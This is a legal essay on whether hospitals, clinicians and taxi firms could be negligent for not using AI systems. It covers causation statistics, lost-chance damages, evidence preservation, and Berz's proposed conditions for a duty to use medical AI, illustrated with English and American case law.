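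Lawyers often ask instead whether the defendant's conduct more than doubled the risk. Here a radiologist misses 20 per cent of tumours without the software and 14 per cent with it, so going without it multiplies the risk by about 1.43. If R is that ratio, the share of missed tumours that the software would have caught is:

1 − 1/R

This comes to 30 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent only when R is more than 2.

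The best medical evidence falls well short of that. In the Swedish screening trial, interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, so R is about 1.14, and a woman with an interval cancer could argue for only about a 12 per cent chance that AI would have spared her. The figures for driving are much stronger. Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than expected for human drivers, so R is about 5.6. Someone hit by an ordinary taxi would have a good statistical case, but would still need to show that the taxi firm could have used such a car.

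### Are statistics enough?

English judges have not settled whether a figure above 50 per cent would be enough by itself. CMS Law-Now's *XYZ & Others v Schering Healthcare, Organon and Wyeth* (2002) describes a product liability claim by women who had taken "third generation" contraceptive pills, which allegedly carried a higher risk of blood clots than the previous generation. Both sides accepted that the claims would fail unless the newer pills more than doubled the risk. The judge found that the risk was about 1.7 times as high, so the women lost. On that figure, ten of every 17 women who had a clot on the newer pills would have had one on the older pills too.

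The fullest discussion is in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Enid Costello, who worked mostly in the office of a steel drum factory, died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Dust at the factory had raised her risk from 24 cases per million to about 28, an increase of 18 per cent. Her daughter still won because, under a special rule in English law for mesothelioma, an employer is liable if it materially increased the risk. Judges created the rule because nobody can tell which asbestos fibres caused the disease. They also applied it to lung cancer in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), where six employers had exposed a man to asbestos and each had to pay in proportion to the risk it had added.

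A patient with a missed tumour could not use this rule, which the courts have kept narrow. Outside it, the judges in *Sienkiewicz* differed in emphasis on whether a doubled risk could serve as proof. Lord Phillips saw no objection in principle to using it in some cases, if the data were sound, but he called a ratio just over 2 a "tenuous basis" for a conclusion. Lord Rodger thought a court normally needed some further evidence about the individual. Lord Phillips discussed an old example of the problem with relying on statistics alone. If a town has three blue taxis and one yellow one, and an unidentified taxi knocks someone down, few people would make the blue company pay merely because it owns most of the taxis.

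According to case notes by Guildhall Chambers, the High Court accepted the doubling test the following year in claims over lung and skin cancer. A patient whose only evidence was strong average results would therefore have an arguable but insecure case.

### Running the old scan through the software

With software, the patient can often get the further evidence Lord Rodger wanted. The hospital has usually kept the patient's scan, and an expert can run it through the system, whereas nobody can go back and give a patient a drug he never received. Berz argues that a patient can rarely show that an AI system's general superiority would have been decisive for a particular patient and doctor. Berz is right that average performance alone rarely proves this, but the argument seems too pessimistic when the scan still exists.

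Researchers have tested AI software on earlier mammograms from women whose cancers screening missed. In Lång and colleagues' 2021 study of 429 women with interval cancers, the software gave 143 of the earlier mammograms its highest risk score, 10. In 83 of those, or 19.3 per cent of all the women, it had marked the right place and radiologists looking back could see at least slight signs of cancer. Only those 83 women would have good evidence that the software could have helped them. In a similar Norwegian study by Larsen and colleagues in 2022, the software gave its top score to 92 of 205 interval cancers, or 45 per cent. A high score does not prove that the software had found the tumour, so the share of women it could have helped was probably lower.

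In both studies, most patients would have lost their cases if they had relied on the average results. Rerunning the scans through the software shows which patients it might have helped, but this evidence can also mislead a court in several ways.

The first mistake to avoid is testing the scan with a later version of the software. If an expert's 2026 model correctly marks a 2024 scan, that does not show that a model available to the hospital in 2024 would have done the same. The newer model may even have been trained on that scan.

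The choice of threshold matters just as much. Lång and colleagues' figure of 19.3 per cent assumed that the software would flag about 10 per cent of women. The figure fell to 11.2 per cent when the software flagged 4 per cent of women, and to 4.7 per cent when it flagged 1 per cent. For comparison, radiologists in the control group of the Swedish trial recalled about 2 per cent of women. A lawyer who knew there was a tumour could choose the most sensitive threshold and make the software look about four times as useful as it would at the strictest one.

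A general-purpose language model may also give different answers about the same scan, whereas software built to read one kind of scan usually returns the same result each time. If the model finds the tumour in six runs out of 20, the patient can again show only a 30 per cent chance that it would have been found, and an expert would mislead the court by showing only one of those six runs.

An injured person's lawyers can also test several products and rely on whichever one catches the tumour. If five systems each had a 30 per cent chance of catching it, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 83 per cent. Real systems tend to miss the same tumours, so the true figure would be lower, but the court should still ask which product this hospital would probably have bought.

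The last problem is that an expert who knows where the tumour was may count a vague AI mark nearby as a success. A fairer test would mix the patient's scan with a few hundred others from the same month, most of them normal, and give them to radiologists who do not know which is which.

Driving cases are harder to replay than cases involving scans. The software would have received the same scan, but a crash has to be reconstructed from skid marks, video and the car's data, and the other driver might have reacted differently to a different car.

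### Would anyone have acted on the mark?

The test with mixed scans would also help the patient show that the radiologist would have acted on the AI's mark. If seven out of ten radiologists ordered more tests after seeing the mark, the patient's own radiologist probably would have too.

The patient must prove this on the balance of probabilities. In the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), Lord Hoffmann explained that a claimant must show what he, or someone for whom the defendant is responsible, would probably have done without the negligence. In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol* (1962), a steel erector fell to his death after his employer failed to provide a safety belt. His widow lost because he would probably not have worn one.

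A hospital could try the same defence, arguing that its radiologists ignored most of what such software marked. That defence would reward bad habits, but *Bolitho* limits it. If the radiologist would have ignored the mark, the court also asks whether ignoring it would have been negligent. When only one mark in 12 is a real tumour, it might be reasonable to dismiss a faint one, but probably not a large new shadow with a high score.

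Each step in a patient's case can be likely even though all of them together are unlikely. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the software would have marked the tumour, a 70 per cent chance that the radiologist would have acted on the mark, and an 80 per cent chance that earlier treatment would have worked. If these chances are independent, the chance of all three is only 39 per cent. English courts treat a past event that was more likely than not as certain, so a judge who applied that rule to each step in turn would find for the patient, while a judge who considered the combined chance would not. The second approach fits better with the patient's burden of proving that he would probably have avoided the harm.

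### When the patient would probably have died anyway

In *Gregg v Scott*, a doctor told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. Statistics for similar patients suggested that the delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42 per cent to 25. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived ten years even with prompt treatment.

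Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought that losing a 45 per cent chance of recovery was as real a loss as losing a 55 per cent chance. Lady Hale disagreed, with some regret. She reasoned that if courts awarded damages for lost chances, a patient whose doctor had probably caused him to lose a leg worth £100,000 might receive only £90,000, because there was a 10 per cent chance that he would have lost it anyway. If patients could choose between full damages for probable harm and proportionate damages for a lost chance, almost every negligent doctor would have to pay something. She also pointed out that a patient like Gregg might recover smaller sums for extra pain or a somewhat shorter life expectancy. Nobody had argued this at the trial, but the man with the missed tumour should.

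Many American states allow damages for lost chances. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a case before the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a doctor treated a man's stomach pains as heartburn for years without ordering the tests that would have found his cancer. The jury decided that the man had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival when the doctor was first negligent. It valued his death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5 per cent of that, $328,125. The court upheld the award and said that most states that had considered the question accepted such claims in some form. It argued that the all-or-nothing rule protects even very careless doctors from liability to their sickest patients.

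According to *Loss of Chance, Probabilistic Cause, and Damage Calculations* (2013), the court and several others made a mathematical error in calculating damages. Gregg's figures illustrate one difficulty. Subtracting 25 from 42 gives a loss of 17 percentage points. But if 100 such patients are treated late, 75 die within ten years, and 17 of those 75 would have lived with prompt treatment. For a patient who has died, the chance that the delay was to blame is therefore 17 in 75, or about 23 per cent.

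Hospitals without AI could owe much more if they had to pay for lost chances. If the system catches 30 per cent of missed tumours, a hospital that failed to use it would have harmed 60 of the 200 patients, but the English rule could let it pay none of them. If it paid each of the 200 patients 30 per cent of their loss, the total would match the harm, but 140 of them would receive money for harm the hospital had not caused. Running the 200 scans through the system would identify the 60, and the hospital could then pay them in full.

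Courts should not award damages for a lost chance when a test can settle what the AI would have done. Nobody can check afterwards how a treatment would have turned out, but an expert can often find out whether a particular program would have marked a particular scan. The House of Lords took a similar view in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, where a hospital was slow to diagnose a boy's broken hip. His fall had either destroyed the blood supply to the joint or left enough to save it. The judges refused to award him damages for a 25 per cent chance that enough had been left, because that was already settled when he arrived at the hospital.

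### Keeping the evidence

A fair test depends on records from the time of the scan. The hospital needs to have kept the original image file, because a compressed copy may lack details the software would have used. Someone, probably the manufacturer, needs to have kept a working copy of the version then on sale and a record of its recommended threshold. Both sides' experts should agree on the version, threshold and number of runs before anyone sees a result.

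The best record would come from a hospital that was trying the software in shadow mode when it scanned the patient. The log would show what the system found before anyone knew the outcome, and which version and threshold it used. But the hospital might not have kept the log. Berz notes that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months, and the missed tumour was discovered after eight months.

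English courts may draw an adverse inference, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. Berz traces the idea to *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). In that case, a goldsmith kept the stones from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found, and the jury had to assume they were of the finest quality. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer should have measured noise levels but had not, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge drew no such inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it.

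A hospital that deleted a scan it was required to keep would therefore be in a weak position. A hospital that had never used AI would have no logs to lose, and a court could hardly blame it if the manufacturer had discarded the old version of the software. Even when the hospital is at fault, a court should not assume that the software would certainly have found the tumour if it catches only 30 per cent of the tumours that radiologists miss. The approach in *Keefe* is better because the court can view the patient's other evidence favourably while still considering how likely the software was to find the tumour.

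American federal courts are stricter about when jurors may hold the loss of electronic records against a party. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to keep it from the other side. A hospital that deleted its shadow-mode results in a routine clear-out would probably escape that presumption, although the judge could still order lesser measures to make up for the loss.

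## What should be shown before failing to use AI counts as negligence?

A patient who proves that an AI program would have found his tumour still loses unless the hospital should have been using it. No court has decided what a patient must show to prove that a hospital should have been using AI. Berz offers the most detailed proposal and argues that better average results are not enough.

### Berz's conditions

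Berz first asks whether a doctor may lawfully use the system, because the law cannot require something that would itself be careless. In Britain and the EU, a diagnostic program needs a safety mark, and an independent body has to review most such programs first. Patients must also know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis. If a doctor knows that a program works less well for people like her patient, she may have to tell the patient.

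The mark only permits use, while a duty to use also depends on a recommendation from a body such as NICE or one of the royal colleges that represent British medical specialties. Regulators mainly check that a product is safe and technically sound, whereas NICE assesses whether it improves care and is worth the money. Doctors must also be able to learn about the system's purpose, training data and weaknesses before they adopt it. Berz argued in *From Optional to Obligatory* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) that such openness and official guidance could make up for what an individual doctor cannot know.

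Once a system meets these conditions, Berz would expect the doctor to use it or explain why she did not. She could say that the system was unavailable, that the patient was unlike the people it was designed for, that he had refused it, or that there was evidence of bias in the training data. General unease or a few stories about mistakes would not be enough.

A duty to follow a particular output also requires reasons that a clinician can understand. Berz gives the example of a program that reports only "malignancy risk: 0.72". A better display would list the features behind the figure, such as the size and growth of the lesion, show how uncertain the figure is, and warn the doctor if the patient is unlike the people in the training data. The doctor could then compare the program's reasons with what she knows about the patient. Without such reasons, Berz would leave the decision to the doctor.

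Berz wrote mainly about English law and about programs that find patterns in medical data, and left out generative AI. She also expects endorsement to matter less over time, because once doctors routinely rely on a system, professional custom will serve the same purpose. Nobody appears to have published a full reply to Berz's March 2026 article, but several of her conditions are open to challenge.

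### Better than which doctor?

Berz points out that a system better than the average doctor may not be better than the doctor who is being sued. Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists and a program that finds 84 of every 100 tumours. Three of the radiologists find 90, four find 80 and three find 70, so their average is 80. If they all had to accept the program's answers, each of the three best would find six fewer tumours in every 100, and each of the three weakest would find 14 more. Berz is right that such a rule would harm the best radiologists' patients.

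The same figures support a duty to have the program. Software and people tend to miss different tumours. If the program marked five of the ten tumours that the best radiologists miss, even they could find 95 of 100 with its help. The hospital also has to choose for all ten radiologists, so it needs to compare the program with their average.

The argument also fits badly with the objective standard of care, which Berz accepts. Under that standard, a weak radiologist cannot excuse herself by saying she did her best, and she is the one the program would help most. An exceptional radiologist could fairly say that her unaided reading was already better than the law requires, but she should have to show it. Her hospital could test her on a few hundred old scans with known outcomes. Seniority would be a poor substitute for that test, because Berz cites research from Harvard Medical School in which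 AI helped some radiologists and hindered others, and years of experience did not reliably predict which.

### Must the doctor understand the answer?

Berz would let a doctor disregard an unexplained output even if the system is usually right. Suppose a program and a doctor disagree about 100 patients, and the program is right about 70 of them and the doctor about the other 30. If she always keeps to her own view, 70 patients get the wrong diagnosis, compared with 30 if she always defers to the program. The freedom to ignore unexplained answers could therefore lead to 40 more wrong diagnoses.

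Explanations may also help less than Berz's condition assumes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases with an AI's diagnosis. When the researchers deliberately biased the AI, the clinicians' accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on, which should have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance. Berz lists this kind of image among the tools that could satisfy her condition, though she accepts that explanations can overwhelm doctors.

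Babic and colleagues, whom Berz cites, go further in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). Many explanations come from a second, simpler program that imitates the AI, so they may not reflect how the AI reached its answer. Babic and colleagues would rather regulators asked for good trials.

Berz's condition still has a sound purpose, because a doctor who knows why the program flagged a patient can tell when it is missing a fact she knows. Software that marks scans can easily meet it, because the mark shows the radiologist where to look. The condition matters most when a program gives only a score.

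A duty to check again would be a reasonable compromise when a well-tested system disagrees with the doctor and gives no reasons. The doctor might ask a colleague or order another test. If the colleague was right about 80 of the 100 patients, only 20 would get the wrong diagnosis, but this would take 100 extra consultations. Berz comes close to this position. She suggests automatic human review of some serious disagreements, and thinks that an unexplained answer may oblige a doctor to investigate further when the patient's life is at risk. The duty should apply whether the system's unexplained answer is an alarm or an all-clear.

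### Does endorsement bring back custom?

Judge Hand refused to let tug owners set their own standard of care. The medical profession may seem to have kept the power to set its own if a duty to use AI depends on approval from NICE or a royal college.

The comparison is partly unfair, because custom shows only how many people use a device, while NICE examines whether it works. NICE can recommend a product that few people have bought or hold back a popular one. A body that could require trials before hospitals adopted fetal monitoring might have prevented many of the caesareans that followed.

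Berz's rule creates a difficulty when the official body has not decided. Nobody in the *T.J. Hooper* litigation pointed to an official recommendation that tugs carry radios. In 1986 the American anaesthetists' society had only "encouraged" the use of the carbon dioxide monitor that LaVerne Thompson's hospital lacked. Both claims succeeded, but both might have failed if the law had first required a firm endorsement. A committee works through its list in its own order, sometimes over years, and under Berz's rule that delay would protect every hospital in the country, however good the evidence had become.

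Courts would do better to treat endorsement as strong evidence that reasonable care requires a system, and the lack of it as weaker evidence that it does not. A patient whose preferred system had no endorsement would then need other evidence, such as a large trial in similar hospitals. *Bolitho* already allows English patients to make that argument, though judges seldom accept it. American courts that follow the 2024 restatement would give endorsement much less weight than Berz does, at least when it helps the patient.

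Manufacturers face a stricter test than doctors. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025) explains that American product liability law often looks at the state of the art, meaning what was technologically feasible at the time. In *Chown v. USM Corp.*, Iowa's Supreme Court refused to excuse a whole industry for failing to make feasible safety improvements. Courts instead judge architects and engineers, like doctors, by what their peers ordinarily do. A company that sold a scanner without a feasible warning system could therefore be liable where the hospital using the scanner would not be.

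### What official bodies have endorsed

Very few medical AI systems have the kind of endorsement Berz has in mind. Under NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), hospitals may use certain programs that look for broken bones while the makers collect evidence for two years. NICE will then decide whether the programs are ready for routine use. NICE considered the clinical risk low because it expects professionals to use the software in addition to standard care. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) sets similar conditions for colonoscopy software, even though randomised trials support the software. NICE may revise or withdraw that guidance.

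The guidance permits hospitals to use the software on these terms but does not advise every hospital to have it. A hospital that waits is not departing from the guidance, so even Berz's presumption of negligence would not apply to it.

NICE was more cautious about software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays, the closest match to the man with the missed tumour. In 2023 it listed 13 products and concluded that all needed more research. It wanted companies, research grants or other funds outside the core NHS budget to pay for them. But in June 2026 ministers promised £20 million to put this "proven technology" into every English trust by 2029, in the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*.

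A patient might rely on that promise as Judge Clark relied on the coming deadline for automatic couplers. The trust could reply that it has until 2029, and that the government praised the software mainly for speed, since more than four million patients had received a faster diagnosis or all-clear. Berz rightly separates tools that shorten a queue from tools that improve diagnosis, because a shorter wait does not prove that the software finds tumours radiologists miss.

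The evidence for AI is strongest in breast screening, but official advice is divided. The UK National Screening Committee's *Use of AI in breast cancer screening* (2021) found the evidence too weak to recommend AI. That was reasonable when MASAI, the large Swedish trial, had only just begun recruiting. Some British results have supported the committee's caution. Radiologists in Derby found that their AI software recalled more women than human readers did and missed significantly more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study*. But Google's system identified 25 per cent of the interval cancers that ordinary screening had missed, according to CMOtech UK's *AI tool boosts NHS breast cancer screening accuracy* (2026).

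The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour two radiologists with AI over two without it, and advise against using one radiologist with AI. In the July 2026 version, both recommendations were conditional, meaning that programmes could reasonably choose differently, and the certainty of the evidence was rated very low. Ten Italian scientific societies, however, would let AI decide which mammograms need one reader and which need two, but would not let it replace the second radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*.

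This advice would help defend a hospital that used AI alongside two radiologists, but it is a poor basis for calling a hospital negligent for not using it, because the experts thought reasonable programmes might differ.

### What clearance to sell proves

The United States has no national body quite like NICE, so a patient's lawyer may point instead to clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The US Supreme Court said in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this process focuses on equivalence rather than safety. Clearance meets Berz's first condition because it shows that a hospital could lawfully buy the product for a stated purpose, but it does not show that patients do better when the product is used.

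Even the FDA's stricter approval process has let through software that turned out not to help. In 1998 it approved a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, a predecessor of today's AI. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for such programs, and most clinics bought one. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without the software.

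For much of that period, a clinic without the software departed from its profession's usual practice, but its patients lost nothing. This history is the best argument for Berz's demand for more than a licence. Today's systems are far better, and MASAI was the kind of randomised trial the older software never had, but a product's clearance alone should not persuade a court.

### Proposals for an earlier duty

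Froomkin and colleagues expected the duty to arise without any official endorsement. Practising lawyers have mostly taken positions between theirs and Berz's. Kennedys, a British law firm, wrote in 2025 that doctors had no duty to use AI, but that it would not be a big step for the courts to create one, or even a duty to defer to AI. Korinek, an economist quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* (2025), was closer to Berz and wanted an established consensus first, with professional guidelines and validated standards.

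Annmarie Giblin, a lawyer quoted in the same article, described a clinic that could have used AI in reading a patient's mammogram but chose not to. Giblin thought that choice alone could be seen as malpractice. A court would probably want to know why the clinic made it. If the software was already installed and approved for the task, the burden of using it would be small under Hand's formula. If the clinic first had to buy and test the software, the case against the clinic would be much weaker.

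A duty to tell patients about AI could arise before a duty to use it. Brian Anderson, who runs the non-profit Coalition for Health AI, thought that providers who do not use AI should tell patients and get their consent. Kennedys expected that doctors might have to discuss AI options under *Montgomery*, the case on informing patients about risks and alternatives.

A duty to tell patients about AI is attractive because telling them takes almost no effort. Some American clinics already offer an AI reading of a mammogram for an extra fee, so women there have a real choice. In an NHS hospital without the software, a woman could only accept the scan without AI or have no scan, so her consent would mean little. English law would also limit the duty, because in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need not discuss alternatives they think unreasonable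 if a responsible body of medical opinion agrees. A patient who could not show that her doctor should have used AI would therefore struggle to show that the doctor should have mentioned it.

### Who should set the duty?

In an American state that judges doctors by reasonable care, a jury could already find a clinic negligent for not using AI if experts testified that competent clinics use it. But the verdict would bind nobody else, and the next jury could disagree, as the appeal court in Thompson's case acknowledged. Jurors also seldom hear about the patients whom false alarms would have harmed.

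Professional guidelines reach every doctor at once and are written by people who have read the trials. Targeted Oncology (2026) reported in April that an influential American cancer guideline had added AI to its criteria for identifying women at increased risk of breast cancer. A woman now meets the criteria if an AI analysis of her mammogram puts her chance of developing the disease in the next five years at 1.7 per cent or more. This software predicts future cancers and does not help to read the scan. Only one such model was on sale, so any legal duty based on the guideline would, for a time, amount to a duty to buy one company's product. Courts would therefore have good reason to ask who had funded the experts who wrote the guideline.

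Regulators can set a date and give everyone time to prepare. NICE is moving in this direction. HTN's *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll out* (2026) describes a programme under which the NHS will pay for proven devices and make them available everywhere. AI for chest X-rays was one of the technologies NICE was considering. A trust that ignored such a programme would have much more to explain than one that declined an optional product.

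The legal effect of a mandate varies between countries. Berz notes that in Germany, breaking a law meant to protect patients can itself give an injured patient a claim, whereas in England a breach of statute does not by itself create one. Mandates also become outdated when they name a product. The American rule on automatic braking avoids this by specifying what a car must be able to do, but its deadline may still slip by two years.

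Legislatures can shield people from liability rather than expose them to it. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some claims when a professional uses their product, provided the developers publish how it works and where it fails. The professional would remain responsible. The bill does not cover failure to use AI, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it by January 2027. The American Medical Association wants protection for doctors as well.

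Maine tried a narrower shield in the 1990s. Doctors in a few specialties could defend themselves by showing that they had followed official guidelines, and patients could not use a departure from the guidelines against a doctor. Doctors rarely used the defence in court. A shield for AI might matter more, because doctors say they fear being blamed for its mistakes. But patients injured by those mistakes would then need compensation from somewhere else. For cases where nobody can trace the error, Berz mentions no-fault schemes, which pay injured people whether or not anyone was careless.

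A legislature can also rule out a duty to use AI. Illinois has barred therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions since August 2025, so a therapist there cannot be negligent for not letting AI make them, whatever the trials show.

### Three systems compared

| System | Evidence held | Evidence missing | Likely legal answer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI support in breast screening | MASAI: 29 per cent more cancers found, with hardly any extra false alarms | Effect on deaths; a clear fall in interval cancers; a large British trial | England: not negligent to go without. United States: arguable, especially if the clinic already had the software |
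| General language model used for diagnosis | Better than doctors on written cases and emergency records | Large trials with real patients; how often it finds disease in healthy people; endorsement | No duty to use it. A doctor who consulted it and dismissed a serious warning may have to explain why |
| Driverless taxi | Waymo: about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than average drivers | Enough miles to measure deaths; a comparison with sober professional drivers; results for other companies | No duty on passengers, private drivers or rival taxi firms |

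English breast screening is a national programme, so a single hospital that added AI would be changing a service that others designed. The NHS is now waiting for EDITH, a British trial that will compare ordinary screening with two uses of AI (University of Warwick, *EDITH*). In one, the software looks for cancers after the human reader, and in the other it first sorts the scans into high and low risk. A human expert will read every image. Recruitment began on 23 November and will take about three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

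While it runs, the trial gives English hospitals a strong defence, because it would be odd to call them careless for not using something the health service is still testing. Xinhua reports that the NHS will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method. If it does, a programme that did not change would need a good reason. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists, so a shortage of staff to install and check the software might be one such reason.

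Language models don't fit Berz's conditions well, since her article excludes them and a general model usually has no clearance as a diagnostic device. Textbooks and search engines have no such clearance either, yet a doctor who never looked anything up could still be negligent. A duty to use them is more likely to come from the ordinary expectation that doctors keep up with their field. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), a patient's arm was paralysed after being held in an awkward position during an operation. A medical journal had warned of the danger six months earlier, but the anaesthetist had not read the article. The Court of Appeal excused him because no doctor can read everything.

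That excuse gets weaker when a program can search the literature in seconds. A doctor who was puzzled by a patient's symptoms for weeks and asked neither a colleague nor a program could be in legal trouble even if no trial had tested the program. The claim would be that she failed to seek help, and the program would be one of several ways to get it. Berz's warning about programs that give inconsistent answers would still apply, so a doctor should treat the program's reply as a suggestion to investigate.

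Driverless taxis need a different test. Berz's condition about interpretable outputs serves no purpose here, because a passenger does not have to understand why the car turned left and no driver is there to accept or reject its advice. The test should be the crash record and whether outsiders can check it, and Waymo does better on both than most medical AI. The obstacle to finding a rival taxi firm negligent is that it cannot buy Waymo's system.

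The first plausible defendant is therefore a customer, such as a hospital that books taxis to take frail patients home in a city where Waymo operates. The hospital could choose the safer car at little extra cost. It would probably still win a negligence suit today, since a licensed taxi with a competent driver is a reasonable way to send someone home, and a frail passenger may need the driver's help getting to the door.
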